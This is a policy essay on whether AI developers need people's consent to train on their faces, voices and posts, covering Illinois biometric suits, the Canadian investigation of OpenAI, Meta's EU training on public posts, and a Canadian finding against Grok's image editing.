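The federal appeals court ruled on 1 April 2026 that the new limit covers cases already pending. According to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), the court reasoned that the amendment changed only what people can recover, not what companies may do, and that Illinois applies such changes to existing cases. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* warns that Illinois's appellate courts, which had not yet decided the point, may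 disagree.

The amendment helps an employer with a fingerprint clock far more than it helps an AI company. The employer scans a few people thousands of times, whereas a company gathering training data may measure a million people once each. If all of those people were entitled to sue in Illinois, the company could still owe up to $1 billion in damages for negligence.

### Suits over AI training and voice cloning

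In May 2026 a group of Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine related suits over AI voice products. The defendants include Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Loevy & Loevy. In the firm's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, took voiceprints from their published recordings without asking, while its licensing marketplace lets celebrities such as Michael Caine approve each commercial use of their voices.

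The plaintiffs claim damages separately under five parts of the Act, for a total of $25,000 per person at the highest rate. They also want the court to order ElevenLabs to destroy its models or retrain them without the plaintiffs' data. If the court agreed, people could use the Act to withdraw their voices from a trained model, though this would be very expensive for the company.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty is showing that a particular company used their recordings, since ElevenLabs has not published a list of the speakers it trained on. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported that Google and Meta asked judges in late July to dismiss the cases against them. Drecksler's *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026) reported that both companies argued the narrators had alleged no facts showing that anyone used their voices.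 No decision on those motions had emerged by early December.

Similar gaps have defeated other plaintiffs, and a right to be asked does little for people who cannot find out that a company failed to ask them. In August 2026 the appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal of a suit by Samsung phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. In 2023 Tyrone Brantley sued the maker of Lensa, an app that turns selfies into drawings, alleging that the company had taken his biometric data from LAION-5B, a huge public collection of images, and trained on his face. In August 2024 the judge found that he lacked standing and that the court had no jurisdiction over the company, according to Inside Class Actions' *Judge Makes Class Action Claims Against Magic Avatar AI App Disappear*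 (2024).

### Does making a likeness count as measuring a face?

Clearview measures faces to recognise people, but a generator can work without recognising anybody. Whether the Act still applies depends on two of its definitions. "Biometric information" must be "used to identify an individual", but the definition of "biometric identifiers" lists voiceprints and scans of face geometry without mentioning how they are used.

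Courts have interpreted this differently. In *Lewis v. Maverick Transportation*, a federal judge in southern Illinois held that plaintiffs need not allege that a company uses their data for identification, according to the law firm Troutman. The federal appeals court for the western states took a narrower view in 2024. Clayton Zellmer, who had never had a Facebook account, sued because Facebook had measured his face in his friends' photographs. He lost because the resulting numbers could not be used to identify him.

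In 2026 Judge Susan Illston applied a similar test to voices in *Delgado v. Meta*. Meta said it had never used the plaintiff's recordings to identify her. Illston replied that the Act "applies if it could". She refused to end the case because there was evidence that Meta could link recordings to users' accounts. But she declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint, as Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* notes.

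If this test prevails, whether the Act covers a generator will depend largely on how it works. Some image tools steer the new picture with a template from face-recognition software, which can clearly identify someone. Many voice-cloning systems condense a speaker's voice into numbers that could identify the speaker. Other image tools encode the whole reference image, including clothes and background, and it is much less clear that the result could identify anyone. A trained model's weights are even harder to fit into the Act. If Marta's photograph only slightly improved how a model renders wet hair, nobody can pick her out from the weights, although a company may have measured her face while preparing the training data.

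A suit against Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, may test the point. Cesar Padilla uploaded selfies and asked for a professional headshot, and he alleges that Grok captured his facial measurements without written consent, according to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026). Padilla wanted the picture and objects only to the measuring, whereas Marta objects to the picture. If her colleague uploads her photograph to a tool that makes a face template, the company needs a release from Marta, because the Act requires the signature of the person measured, not the user. That would give her the veto she wants. But the colleague could get the same party picture from a tool that makes no template, and the Act would not require her consent.

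A claim about the finished product may be more useful to people who object to being imitated. David Greene, a former host on the American broadcaster NPR, is suing Google in California over a voice in its NotebookLM software. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a judge let the case go ahead in October 2026. Listeners can judge whether the voice sounds like Greene's without knowing whether anyone extracted a voiceprint.

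### Are private lawsuits a good way to enforce consent?

Critics say the Act mainly rewards lawyers. Steptoe calls it "incredibly attractive" to plaintiffs' lawyers, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce joined other business groups in asking the appeals court to limit damages in pending cases. Facebook's $650 million settlement over face recognition in photographs only partly supports this criticism. The lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15%, and the judge expected each claimant to get at least $345, a fair sum for people who had lost no money. The criticism was stronger when a small employer could face ruin over a fingerprint clock that had harmed nobody, but the 2024 amendment removed most of that risk.

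Critics also say that the Act drives services out of the state, and some companies have withheld features there. In 2018 Google did not offer Illinois users a feature that matched selfies to paintings, and in 2022 Meta switched off some face filters. But both companies did the same in Texas, where only the state's attorney general can enforce the biometric law. The threat of large penalties seems to have been enough to deter them, whether or not individuals could sue. Leaving Illinois also does little to help a company that trains on recordings from the open internet. ElevenLabs could block its customers in Illinois, as the plaintiffs point out, but any Illinois narrators' voices it had already collected would still be in its training data.

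Defenders of the Act reply that companies began to ask for consent only because people could sue. Texas complicates this argument, because the state itself obtained $1.4 billion from Meta, more than twice the Illinois settlement. But Texas passed its law in 2009 and brought its first case under it only in 2022, after private plaintiffs in Illinois, who didn't have to wait for an official to act, had already succeeded.

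It is less clear that the suits made companies ask for consent. Employers can easily collect signatures from their own staff, and ElevenLabs can negotiate with a film star. But Facebook shut down its face-recognition system in 2021 and promised to delete more than a billion templates, while Clearview gave up its private customers and offered an opt-out. Neither asked the people in its photographs for permission. When companies collect faces and voices in bulk, the Act has so far led them to pay, withdraw or fight in court. A similar rule for AI training would probably do the same unless someone found a cheap way to reach the people in the data.

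## ChatGPT in Canada: training on scraped data without consent

Canada already has a consent rule that covers AI training, although legislators didn't write it with AI in mind. Under the federal Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), a company needs a person's consent to collect, use or disclose information about them, unless a specific exception applies. PIPEDA has no general alternative to consent like Europe's "legitimate interests". Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have their own statutes for private companies. The four regulators who enforce these laws jointly investigated OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They published their findings on 6 May 2026 in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026).

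The investigation dealt with text rather than faces, but a forum post about Marta's health is personal information, just as her beach photograph is. A company that copies either one has no contact with her.

### What the regulators examined

In April 2023 someone complained that OpenAI had used their personal information without consent. A month later the federal commissioner's office replaced that complaint with a joint investigation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that then ran ChatGPT. It left out later models and OpenAI's image and video generators. OpenAI first trained each model to predict the next word or part of a word in an enormous body of text, and then refined its answers using example conversations. It drew on four sources:

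- Public web pages made up more than 99% of the text for the first stage, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). OpenAI took them from Wikipedia, from its own crawler, and from archives such as Common Crawl, a non-profit collection of over 250 billion pages.
- News publishers, a stock-image company and other suppliers licensed the remainder to OpenAI.
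- Users supplied their conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI used in the second stage.
- OpenAI's employees and contractors wrote model questions and answers, also for the second stage.

Website owners can block OpenAI's crawler, but the company launched it only in August 2023, after gathering most of the text for these two models.

OpenAI refused to let the regulators inspect its systems, citing security and confidentiality. Much of the technical evidence therefore comes from the company's own descriptions and test results, interviews with its employees, and the federal office's experiments with the chatbot. OpenAI described the personal information in its data as incidental. The regulators accepted that the company had not set out to collect this information, but found that it had collected a great deal.

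### An acceptable purpose and too much data

Canadian privacy law also limits what a company may do even when it has consent. Under PIPEDA, a company may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would find appropriate, and the provinces have comparable tests. All four regulators accepted OpenAI's purpose, because chatbots help people translate, write and program. Quebec's regulator also accepted that a model must be trained on some personal information to learn how such information fits into a sentence and which requests to refuse.

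The regulators objected to how much data OpenAI had collected. The company had removed duplicates, pirated works and pornography, and for GPT-4 it also removed websites that compile people's personal details. But it had kept social media, discussion forums and websites for children. The regulators concluded that the data must have included medical details, political opinions and information about children, some of it posted by someone other than the person it described.

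The regulators argued that OpenAI could have trained its models less intrusively, citing a filter that the company built later. This is weak evidence, since a tool that works in 2025 may not have been available at a similar cost in 2022. A better argument is that OpenAI was already excluding whole categories of website, so it could have excluded children's websites too without developing new tools.

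### Why posting in public was not consent

OpenAI argued that it had implied consent, meaning consent inferred from the circumstances. It cited the benefits of AI, the amount of text that training requires, its published privacy policy and its safeguards. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators applied their joint guidelines, which generally require express consent if the information is sensitive, the person wouldn't reasonably expect the use, or a meaningful risk of significant harm remains. They found that the scraped pages included sensitive information and that people could not have expected this use of the pages.

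Suppose a friend wrote on a travel forum in 2015 that Marta had cancelled a trip because of an operation. Marta may never have seen the post, and even the friend could not have foreseen that a company would train a chatbot on it. OpenAI argued that people who post openly have lower expectations of privacy. It cited an Alberta court's 2025 finding, in a case about Clearview AI, that people who don't use privacy settings expect search engines to index what they post. The regulators answered that search engines were familiar and led readers to the original page, whereas ChatGPT was new and produced its own text, some of it false. Deleting the post from the forum would also not delete the copy OpenAI has already taken.

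OpenAI could ask ChatGPT's users much more easily, because they were on its own website. It showed them a notice once and let them opt out. The same three regulators held that it should have obtained express consent. By October 2023 a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out, but this is weak evidence of what the others wanted. Many probably didn't know about the option, and until April 2024 anyone who used the opt-out in the account settings also had to give up their chat history.

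Quebec's regulator was satisfied with the notice for account holders but not with the default setting. Since 22 September 2023, Quebec has required privacy settings to start at the most protective level, so OpenAI should have kept training on chats off until a user turned it on.

### The exception for "publicly available" information

PIPEDA and the British Columbia and Alberta statutes let companies use "publicly available" information without consent, but regulations under each statute limit that term to much less than the open web. British Columbia's list includes directories, registries and publications, and leaves out social media and search engines. The federal exception doesn't cover social media profiles either. Alberta's exception applies only if it is reasonable to assume that the person provided the information, which rules out the friend's post about Marta.

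OpenAI did not rely on this exception for its scraped pages, though it suggested that some licensed news might qualify. The regulators considered the exception anyway and concluded that text from such varied sources could not generally qualify. The exception's exact limits are still in dispute. In the Clearview case, the Alberta judge struck "magazines, books and newspapers" from the province's definition of a publication, and appeals in that case and a similar one from British Columbia were pending in May 2026. The regulators expected the appeals to affect how much information counts as publicly available, but not their overall conclusion about OpenAI.

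In Quebec, OpenAI relied on a different exception, for journalistic, historical or genealogical material that informs the public. Quebec's regulator applied a court test for journalism, which requires an effort to inform a community, some original production, and a discipline aimed at accuracy and fairness. It found that a chatbot that picks probable words to answer individual questions meets none of these requirements. Archives licensed from newspapers might still qualify for the exception.

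### Where the four regulators disagreed

All four regulators found that OpenAI had broken the law when it trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They disagreed about whether its later safeguards had solved the problem, mainly because their statutes have different rules on implied consent.

| Regulator | What can replace express consent | Outcome on scraped pages |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Implied consent, if the information is not sensitive and people would reasonably expect the use | Conditionally resolved: OpenAI may rely on implied consent for later models while its safeguards work |
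| British Columbia | The person voluntarily gives the company the information for an obvious purpose, or gets a notice and a fair chance to decline | Unresolved; no ruling on later models |
| Alberta | Similar conditions, with slightly different wording | Unresolved; no ruling on later models |
| Quebec | Clear information when a company collects data from the person directly; data from third parties generally requires consent, and a parent or guardian must give it for children under 14 | Unresolved: OpenAI could not show what its sources had told people |

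The laws in British Columbia and Alberta leave little room for interpretation. Marta gave OpenAI no data and received no notice, so she did not consent, regardless of the company's safeguards. Both provinces' regulators concluded that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain, consent" for the scraped data.

PIPEDA has no such checklist, and the federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, used the discretion this gave him. His office reasoned that OpenAI's new filter greatly reduces the amount of private information in training data, and that many people now know roughly how companies train chatbots. It conceded that future training data will still include private individuals, including some whom other people mentioned years ago. Dufresne said in his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* (2026) that OpenAI's measures would address the concerns his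 office had identified under PIPEDA.

This is barely consent, because Marta may expect companies to scrape forums and still not agree to it, just as she may expect pickpockets at a railway station. The reasoning also rewards companies that keep scraping, because the more they scrape, the more people expect it and the easier it becomes to infer consent. In effect, the federal office weighed the remaining risk to privacy against the benefits of the technology. That may be a sensible way to decide, but European law does it openly, under legitimate interests, without assuming that anyone agreed.

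Quebec's regulator thought that a well-informed adult who publishes something online knows that others may reuse it, and that a website's terms could validly warn users about AI training. But it expected OpenAI to check what each source had told people and, when in doubt, to leave the data alone.

The disagreement has had limited practical effect so far. The federal office can only make recommendations. The provincial regulators can issue orders, but in May 2026 they chose to make recommendations and monitor OpenAI's progress.

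### What OpenAI changed, promised and disputed

OpenAI had already made several changes before the regulators published their findings. It had retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, adopted formal rules for how long it keeps data, and trained its current models with the new filter, which masks private people's names, telephone numbers and similar details. It also made further commitments:

- On publication, 6 May 2026: a blog post for Canadians about its privacy practices, which it would promote in the Canadian media.
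- Within three months, by 6 August 2026: a fuller public explanation of its data sources, and a warning about training that people using ChatGPT without an account would see before their first message.
- Within six months, by 6 November 2026: more readable copies of users' data for those who request them, proof that it keeps retired datasets out of model development, and a test of a safeguard that would make ChatGPT refuse to reveal the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives.
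- Every quarter until it has met these commitments: a progress report to the regulators.

These promises fall well short of the regulators' recommendations. The regulators had asked OpenAI to stop collecting training data from social media, forums and other sources with a lot of personal information, and to train future models only on personal information for which it had valid consent. OpenAI promised neither. The regulators had also asked it to remove Canadians' data from its existing models or show why it couldn't, and OpenAI replied that removal is not currently feasible.

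OpenAI disagreed with the findings and said it had complied with the law in most respects. It also argued that Canadian regulators had no authority over what it did before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, when it had no office or staff in the country. The regulators replied that OpenAI had collected Canadians' information before that date and was still using it.

### Can a company ask everyone on the web?

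OpenAI told the regulators that it could not notify the people in its data because it could not identify or locate them from raw text. This is the main objection to requiring consent for training, and it is a good one. To ask Marta for consent to use the forum post, OpenAI would have to work out which Marta the friend meant and then find her address. Doing this for everyone on the web would produce an enormous file on private individuals, a worse intrusion than the training.

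The regulators cited a 2024 ruling against Facebook, in which the Federal Court of Appeal held that a company's legal duties still apply when its own business model makes them impossible to meet. Canada's Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in March 2026 and had not yet ruled when the regulators published their findings. The Federal Court of Appeal's ruling helps to clarify what the law requires, but not whether the law is wise. If the British Columbia and Alberta regulators are right, nobody can lawfully train a model on those provinces' residents in the way OpenAI trained GPT-4. Legislators who think such models are worth having need another way to protect people.

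One option is to filter out personal information, since these laws don't restrict text that identifies nobody. OpenAI reported that its filter caught 98–99% of the personal details in a public test set, after the company tuned it on a small part of that set. If a body of training text contained a billion such details, a filter with that accuracy would miss 10 to 20 million. Removing names isn't always enough, because neighbours may recognise "the baker's daughter who had the operation". OpenAI also has to copy a page before it can filter it, so even a perfect filter might not satisfy a statute that requires consent for collection.

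A stricter technique, differential privacy, adds random noise during training so that no single record can affect the model much. OpenAI pointed to a model that Google trained this way in 2025. Google said the model was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier and needed much more computing power, but it expected further research to narrow the gap.

Developers who licensed their data could negotiate with a manageable number of suppliers. But licensed text made up less than 1% of OpenAI's first-stage training data, and replacing the rest would take about a hundred times as much, which only very rich companies could afford. A publisher's permission also doesn't provide the consent of the people in its articles, since a newspaper can license a report about a man's arrest without asking him. OpenAI now requires suppliers to promise that they have obtained any necessary consent.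 Quebec's regulator accepted this as reasonable, but someone still has to check that the promises are true.

Developers could also collect less data, starting with social media and forums, as the regulators recommended. This would remove many posts about people, including children, who never knew the posts existed. OpenAI objected that models need informal conversation to learn how people talk. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how much conversation a model needs, and the regulators asked the company to establish through research and testing how much personal information is necessary. Training data from news sites and blogs would still mention many people who hadn't consented.

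The remaining option is for legislators to permit training without consent if companies filter their data, leave out sensitive sources, publish what they use and honour objections. European law comes close to this, as Meta's use of public posts with an opt-out shows. People like Marta would lose their veto, and the right to object is a poor substitute. OpenAI excludes someone's information from future training only if it can verify that the information is about that person, which is often impossible for people with common names. For text, this still seems the best of the four options, because it protects people who will never hear from the company without treating them as having agreed.

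A language model can still learn English from text with the names masked, but an image generator can't learn faces if every face in its training pictures is blurred. Licensing, however, is easier for pictures than for text. OpenAI told the regulators that stock-photo companies supply pictures of consenting models. A developer could blur the strangers in scraped photographs and train the generator only on the faces of people who had agreed. The faces would probably be less varied, but nobody would have to trace the strangers to ask for consent. The difficulty of tracing people is an even weaker objection when a user uploads a photograph of one particular person, as in the Canadian case about Grok.

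### A new federal privacy law

The federal and Alberta commissioners both called for new legislation. Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod, said legislators had to find a way to let AI companies continue their work while safeguarding privacy (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report*, 2026).

On 15 June 2026 the federal government introduced Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA. It was the government's third attempt to update the law, according to Karadeglija's *Ottawa to introduce privacy, clean drinking water legislation this week* (2026). The bill would recognise privacy as a fundamental right, set higher standards for children's data and let people request deletion, according to CP24's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026).

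Accounts of the maximum penalties under Bill C-36 differ. *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) gives $10 million or 3% of global revenue, while *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (Parliament Audit, 2026) gives $25 million or 5%. Parliament Audit also reported that the Privacy Commissioner would not enforce the new law and that it was unlikely to take effect before about 2030. The bill was still before Parliament in September 2026. Even if it passes, it cannot amend the British Columbia and Alberta statutes, under which OpenAI's use of scraped pages remains unresolved.

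## Meta in Europe: training on public posts with an opt-out

Since 27 May 2025, Meta has trained AI models on what adults in Europe post publicly on Facebook and Instagram, without asking them first. It relies on legitimate interests, a legal basis that Canada's federal law lacks, and lets people object through a form. If Marta's friend posted the beach photograph on a public Instagram profile, Meta's plan covers it, even though Marta has no account and never sees the form.

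### From the 2024 pause to the 2025 restart

Meta first planned to start the training on 26 June 2024. Users could opt out, but they could not control their data in other people's photos and posts, according to CoinGeek's *European privacy group files complaints against Meta AI data scraping*. Meta said it needed Europeans' public posts so that its Llama language model would reflect their "languages, geography and cultural references", as ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data* reported. The Vienna-based campaign group noyb, led by the activist Max Schrems, complained to 11 national regulators. Meta postponed the training after comments from the Irish regulator, which supervises the company in Europe, according to Ísland.is' *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans’ personal data* (2025).

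In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board how companies could justify training on the basis of legitimate interests. The Board replied that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It confirmed that consent has no priority over the other legal bases and told regulators to decide each case on its facts, without judging Meta or any other company itself. Both sides in the later dispute could therefore find support in the opinion.

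Meta announced in April 2025 that it was restarting AI training and told users through the app or by email, according to Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA*. The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explains that the training covers public posts, comments, photos, videos and captions, however old. Meta says it uses only adults' posts, but some of those posts include pictures of children.

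The German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training began. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, the judges held that Meta did not need separate consent. They found that it had a legitimate purpose, that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that its interest outweighed the rights of users, who had known about the plan since 2024 and could object. The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the ruling convincing and consistent with the views of the Board and the Irish regulator.

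The judgment is final only for the summary proceedings. The parties can still argue the case in full, and the ruling does not bind other courts. Meyer, a journalist at *The Register*, reports that German privacy officials expect the EU's highest court to decide the matter eventually.

### The three-part test

A company that relies on legitimate interests must meet three conditions, and must be able to show regulators that it assessed them carefully:

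1. Legitimate interest: the company's aim is lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative.
2. Necessity: using the data serves that aim, and no less intrusive way of achieving it exists.
3. Balance: the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override the company's interest.

Meta easily meets the first condition. It wants to develop and sell a conversational assistant, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *OLG Koeln zu Training von Meta KI Modellen mit Nutzerdaten* (2025) explains, and the Board gives a conversational agent as an example of a legitimate interest. The Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet) objected in its *Letter to Meta Ireland and Facebook Norway* (2025) that commercial interests cannot justify scraping the web, even to index it, and cited a 2014 judgment against Google. This overstates the judgment, because Google kept indexing the web without asking anyone,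 and people gained a right to have certain links about them removed, which is closer to an opt-out than to consent.

Necessity is harder to show. The Cologne judges accepted that training takes large amounts of data, which nobody can reliably anonymise in full. But they considered only alternatives that would work as well as Meta's plan, and few would, because more data usually makes a model at least slightly better. The EDPB uses similar wording, but in a footnote it also quotes an adviser to the EU's highest court who argued in 2008 that an alternative need only "perform adequately". By that standard, Meta would have to explain why a model trained on less personal data would not be good enough.

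Even the stricter wording leaves Meta with a problem over Marta's picture. A chatbot can learn regional slang and local references from the friend's caption without Marta's face. The Board says that if a company can achieve its aim with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is unnecessary. It also suggests masking personal details where they don't matter to the training. Meta could blur the faces in photographs before training, which would require software to detect faces but not to identify them.

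### Weighing Marta's interests against Meta's

To assess the balance, regulators consider the kind of data, the likely consequences, the person's reasonable expectations and any safeguards. The balance for the same photograph is different for the friend who posted it than for Marta.

| | The friend | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the picture public? | The friend | Somebody else, perhaps without telling her |
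| Relationship with Meta | Has an account | None |
| Notice of the training | In the app or by email | None, unless she follows the news |
| Practical way to object | Fill in the form | None until she learns of both the picture and the training |
| Likely effect of training | Very small | Very small, unless the model memorises the picture |

Marta's expectations count strongly in her favour. The Board tells regulators to ask whether people made the data public themselves, whether they have any link with the company, and whether they know the data is online. It adds that a mention of training in a privacy policy does not prove that people expected it, and Marta had no reason to read Meta's policy.

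The small effect on her counts in Meta's favour. The Board gives no formula for weighing a complete lack of warning against a very small effect, and a judge could reasonably decide either way.

Safeguards might tip the balance, but most of those on the Board's list work only if people know about the training. A waiting period before training gives users time to object, but would not help Marta. A media campaign might reach her, but only masking would protect her without any effort on her part. The Board also lets regulators consider whether a company has limited misuse of the finished model, such as making deepfakes. Such limits would help protect Marta from the colleague who wants a picture of her drunk at a party, but Meta would need them whether or not it had trained on her photograph.

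The ordinary right to object should not count in a company's favor either when its interests are weighed against people's rights. The Board says that measures the law already requires do not count as extra safeguards, and Article 21 of the GDPR already gives people this right. They must give reasons relating to their own situation, and a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. An opt-out that requires no reasons goes further and can count as an extra safeguard, but only for people who know about it.

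Meta's case is therefore much stronger for its own users than for bystanders. For Marta, the necessity condition gives a clearer answer than the balance of interests does. If the chatbot would be just as good with her face blurred, Meta doesn't need to use her face, however little harm that would do.

### Did people expect the training?

The Norwegian Consumer Council argued that people who had posted before Meta announced its plans could not have expected AI training. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, told the Cologne court that he considered it legally possible to train on posts published after mid-2024, heise online reported. That is a sensible cutoff, because people who kept posting publicly after the 2024 announcement had some warning. Meta's plan also includes older posts, such as holiday pictures uploaded in 2012, when users had no warning.

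In August 2025 noyb (2025) published a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, commissioned from the Gallup Institute. Almost 75% had heard of Meta's plans, but only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training. According to Meyer, noyb also said that fewer than half had seen Meta's notifications or emails, and only 21% of young users remembered them. Meta replied that it had notified everyone using its services in the EU. Both claims could be true, because people ignore many notifications.

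The organisation that paid for the survey was considering a class action against Meta, and some users who don't want the training may not care either way. Still, about 750 of the 1,000 had heard of the plans and only about 70 wanted the training, so at least 680 or so knew about it without wanting it. These people can hardly say that the training surprised them, so the survey is weak evidence about expectations. It is better evidence that a company can learn little about what people want from their silence under an opt-out.

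A count of the people who submitted the form would help, but none seems to be public. Even that count would leave out Marta, as does the survey, which covered only Meta users.

### Objecting after the training

Meta's critics also objected to the deadline for opting out. In a letter of 14 May 2025, noyb demanded opt-in consent and complained that Meta honoured objections only if they arrived before it used the data (Brussels Signal, *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data*, 2025). In its letter, Forbrukerrådet pointed out that the GDPR lets people object "at any time", so Meta could not set 27 May as a deadline.

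The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner told users that a late objection would still protect their data from future training. But a late objection could not undo past training. Withdrawing consent would have the same limit, though a consent rule would at least keep pictures of people who never read the notice out of training.

A similar problem would arise if a court decided years later that the training had been unlawful. The EDPB considers what should then happen to the model:

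- If the model still contains personal data and the same company runs it, regulators must decide case by case whether the original breach makes running it unlawful too.
- If another company runs such a model, it should first have checked whether the developer obtained the data lawfully.
- If the developer has made the model anonymous and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not make its use unlawful.

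A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of anyone obtaining personal data about the people it was trained on, either by extracting it from the model or by questioning the model, is insignificant. Regulators can still penalise the original training, but a company that trained unlawfully on Marta's picture might be able to keep benefiting from a model that revealed nothing about her or anyone else.

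### Sensitive data in public posts

Public posts reveal illnesses, religious beliefs and political opinions, and legitimate interests alone cannot justify using such sensitive data. The Cologne court sided with Meta even though the posts might include sensitive data and data about children. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* predicted that this would attract criticism.

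The exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves would not easily cover a friend's caption saying that Marta is recovering from an operation, and Meta would have the same difficulty tracing her to ask for consent that OpenAI had in Canada. Because no filter catches everything, Article 9 might, if applied strictly, prohibit training on any large collection of social media posts. Critics are right that the law as written favours requiring consent here. But Meta cannot realistically ask everyone mentioned in a post, so a workable rule has to specify what companies must do about sensitive data that gets past their filters.

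### The Digital Omnibus

EU legislators are now trying to write such a rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws that included a new GDPR article on using legitimate interests for AI. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that national governments rejected the article in their draft of 15 April 2026. They restored it, as Article 88bis, in the negotiating position they adopted on 21 October.

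Commentators disagree about how much the article would change. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over people who had never been their customers. Cornelißen interprets the article as still requiring companies to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because it refers back to the existing legal basis, which includes that balance. On this reading, Marta would also keep her argument about necessity. But regulators and courts would probably be less willing to rule against training because the law would expressly name it.

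The article would also extend the right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. noyb dismisses this as a right that people already have. The GDPR does give people that right when a company relies on legitimate interests, as Meta does, but not when it relies on, for example, a contract with its customers.

The governments propose a narrow exception for sensitive data. Companies could not deliberately collect it for training, but small amounts could remain in a dataset by accident. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. This is a reasonable response to imperfect filters, but it gives companies little reason to search thoroughly for what remains, such as the caption about Marta's operation, which would stay in the dataset unless Meta found it.

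The governments also want pseudonymised data, which has no names or other direct identifiers, to count as non-personal for a recipient who cannot work out whom it describes. This would help companies that buy text or customer records for training. It should make little difference to photographs, because people can still recognise Marta's face after her name is removed from a picture.

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position, but noyb lists Germany among the position's supporters. The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, since Cornelißen reports that Germany's main criticism concerned trade secrets, not AI training.

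Final negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees on its position, which is expected in February 2027. Its political groups still disagreed widely in October (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026), and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments (GDPR-OMNIBUS, *Data Privacy Ranking*). On 19 November, a coalition including the French human rights league LDH urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

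Some compliance professionals share the campaigners' doubts. The Compliance Institute, a professional body, surveyed 114 senior compliance staff in Ireland's financial sector, and 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without prior consent (Kitson, 2026, *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*). The sample is small and limited to one industry, but that industry has little obvious reason to favour stricter rules.

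### Japan relaxes its consent rule

On 10 July 2026, Japan's parliament eased restrictions on using personal data for AI development and strengthened safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026). The change goes further than the EU governments' proposal because it lets companies use sensitive data deliberately, not just keep what they failed to filter out.

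Accounts differ on how well the law protects people's identities. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that companies may use social media data without consent, including medical histories and criminal records, if the data does not identify anyone. The Japanese Communist Party, which opposed the law, objects in its newspaper that companies may pass on medical histories with real names attached (しんぶん赤旗's *個人情報侵害に道/保護法改定 “ＡＩ開発で提供”/共産党は反対* (2026)). The difference matters for photographs, because a clear picture of Marta's face should not qualify if the data must not identify anyone.

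Rijo (2026), in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data*, reports that draft rules from October would make companies disclose each exempt data-sharing deal on a web page that names both parties. Someone in Marta's position could then find out that a social network had passed data to an AI developer, but not whether the data included her photograph.

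## Grok in Canada: who needed consent for generated sexual images

On 11 June 2026, five weeks after the findings on ChatGPT, Canada's federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, concluded that two of Elon Musk's companies had broken PIPEDA by letting the chatbot Grok turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. The companies were X Corp., which runs the social network X, and xAI, which develops Grok and became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. They argued that users, not the companies, were responsible for what they generated, whereas OpenAI had based its defence on the difficulty of tracing people.

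### How the images spread

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), xAI added Grok's image tools in stages. Grok could generate pictures from August 2024. By about April 2025, users could also ask the @Grok account on X to edit a photograph. In July 2025, xAI introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping the original person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted.

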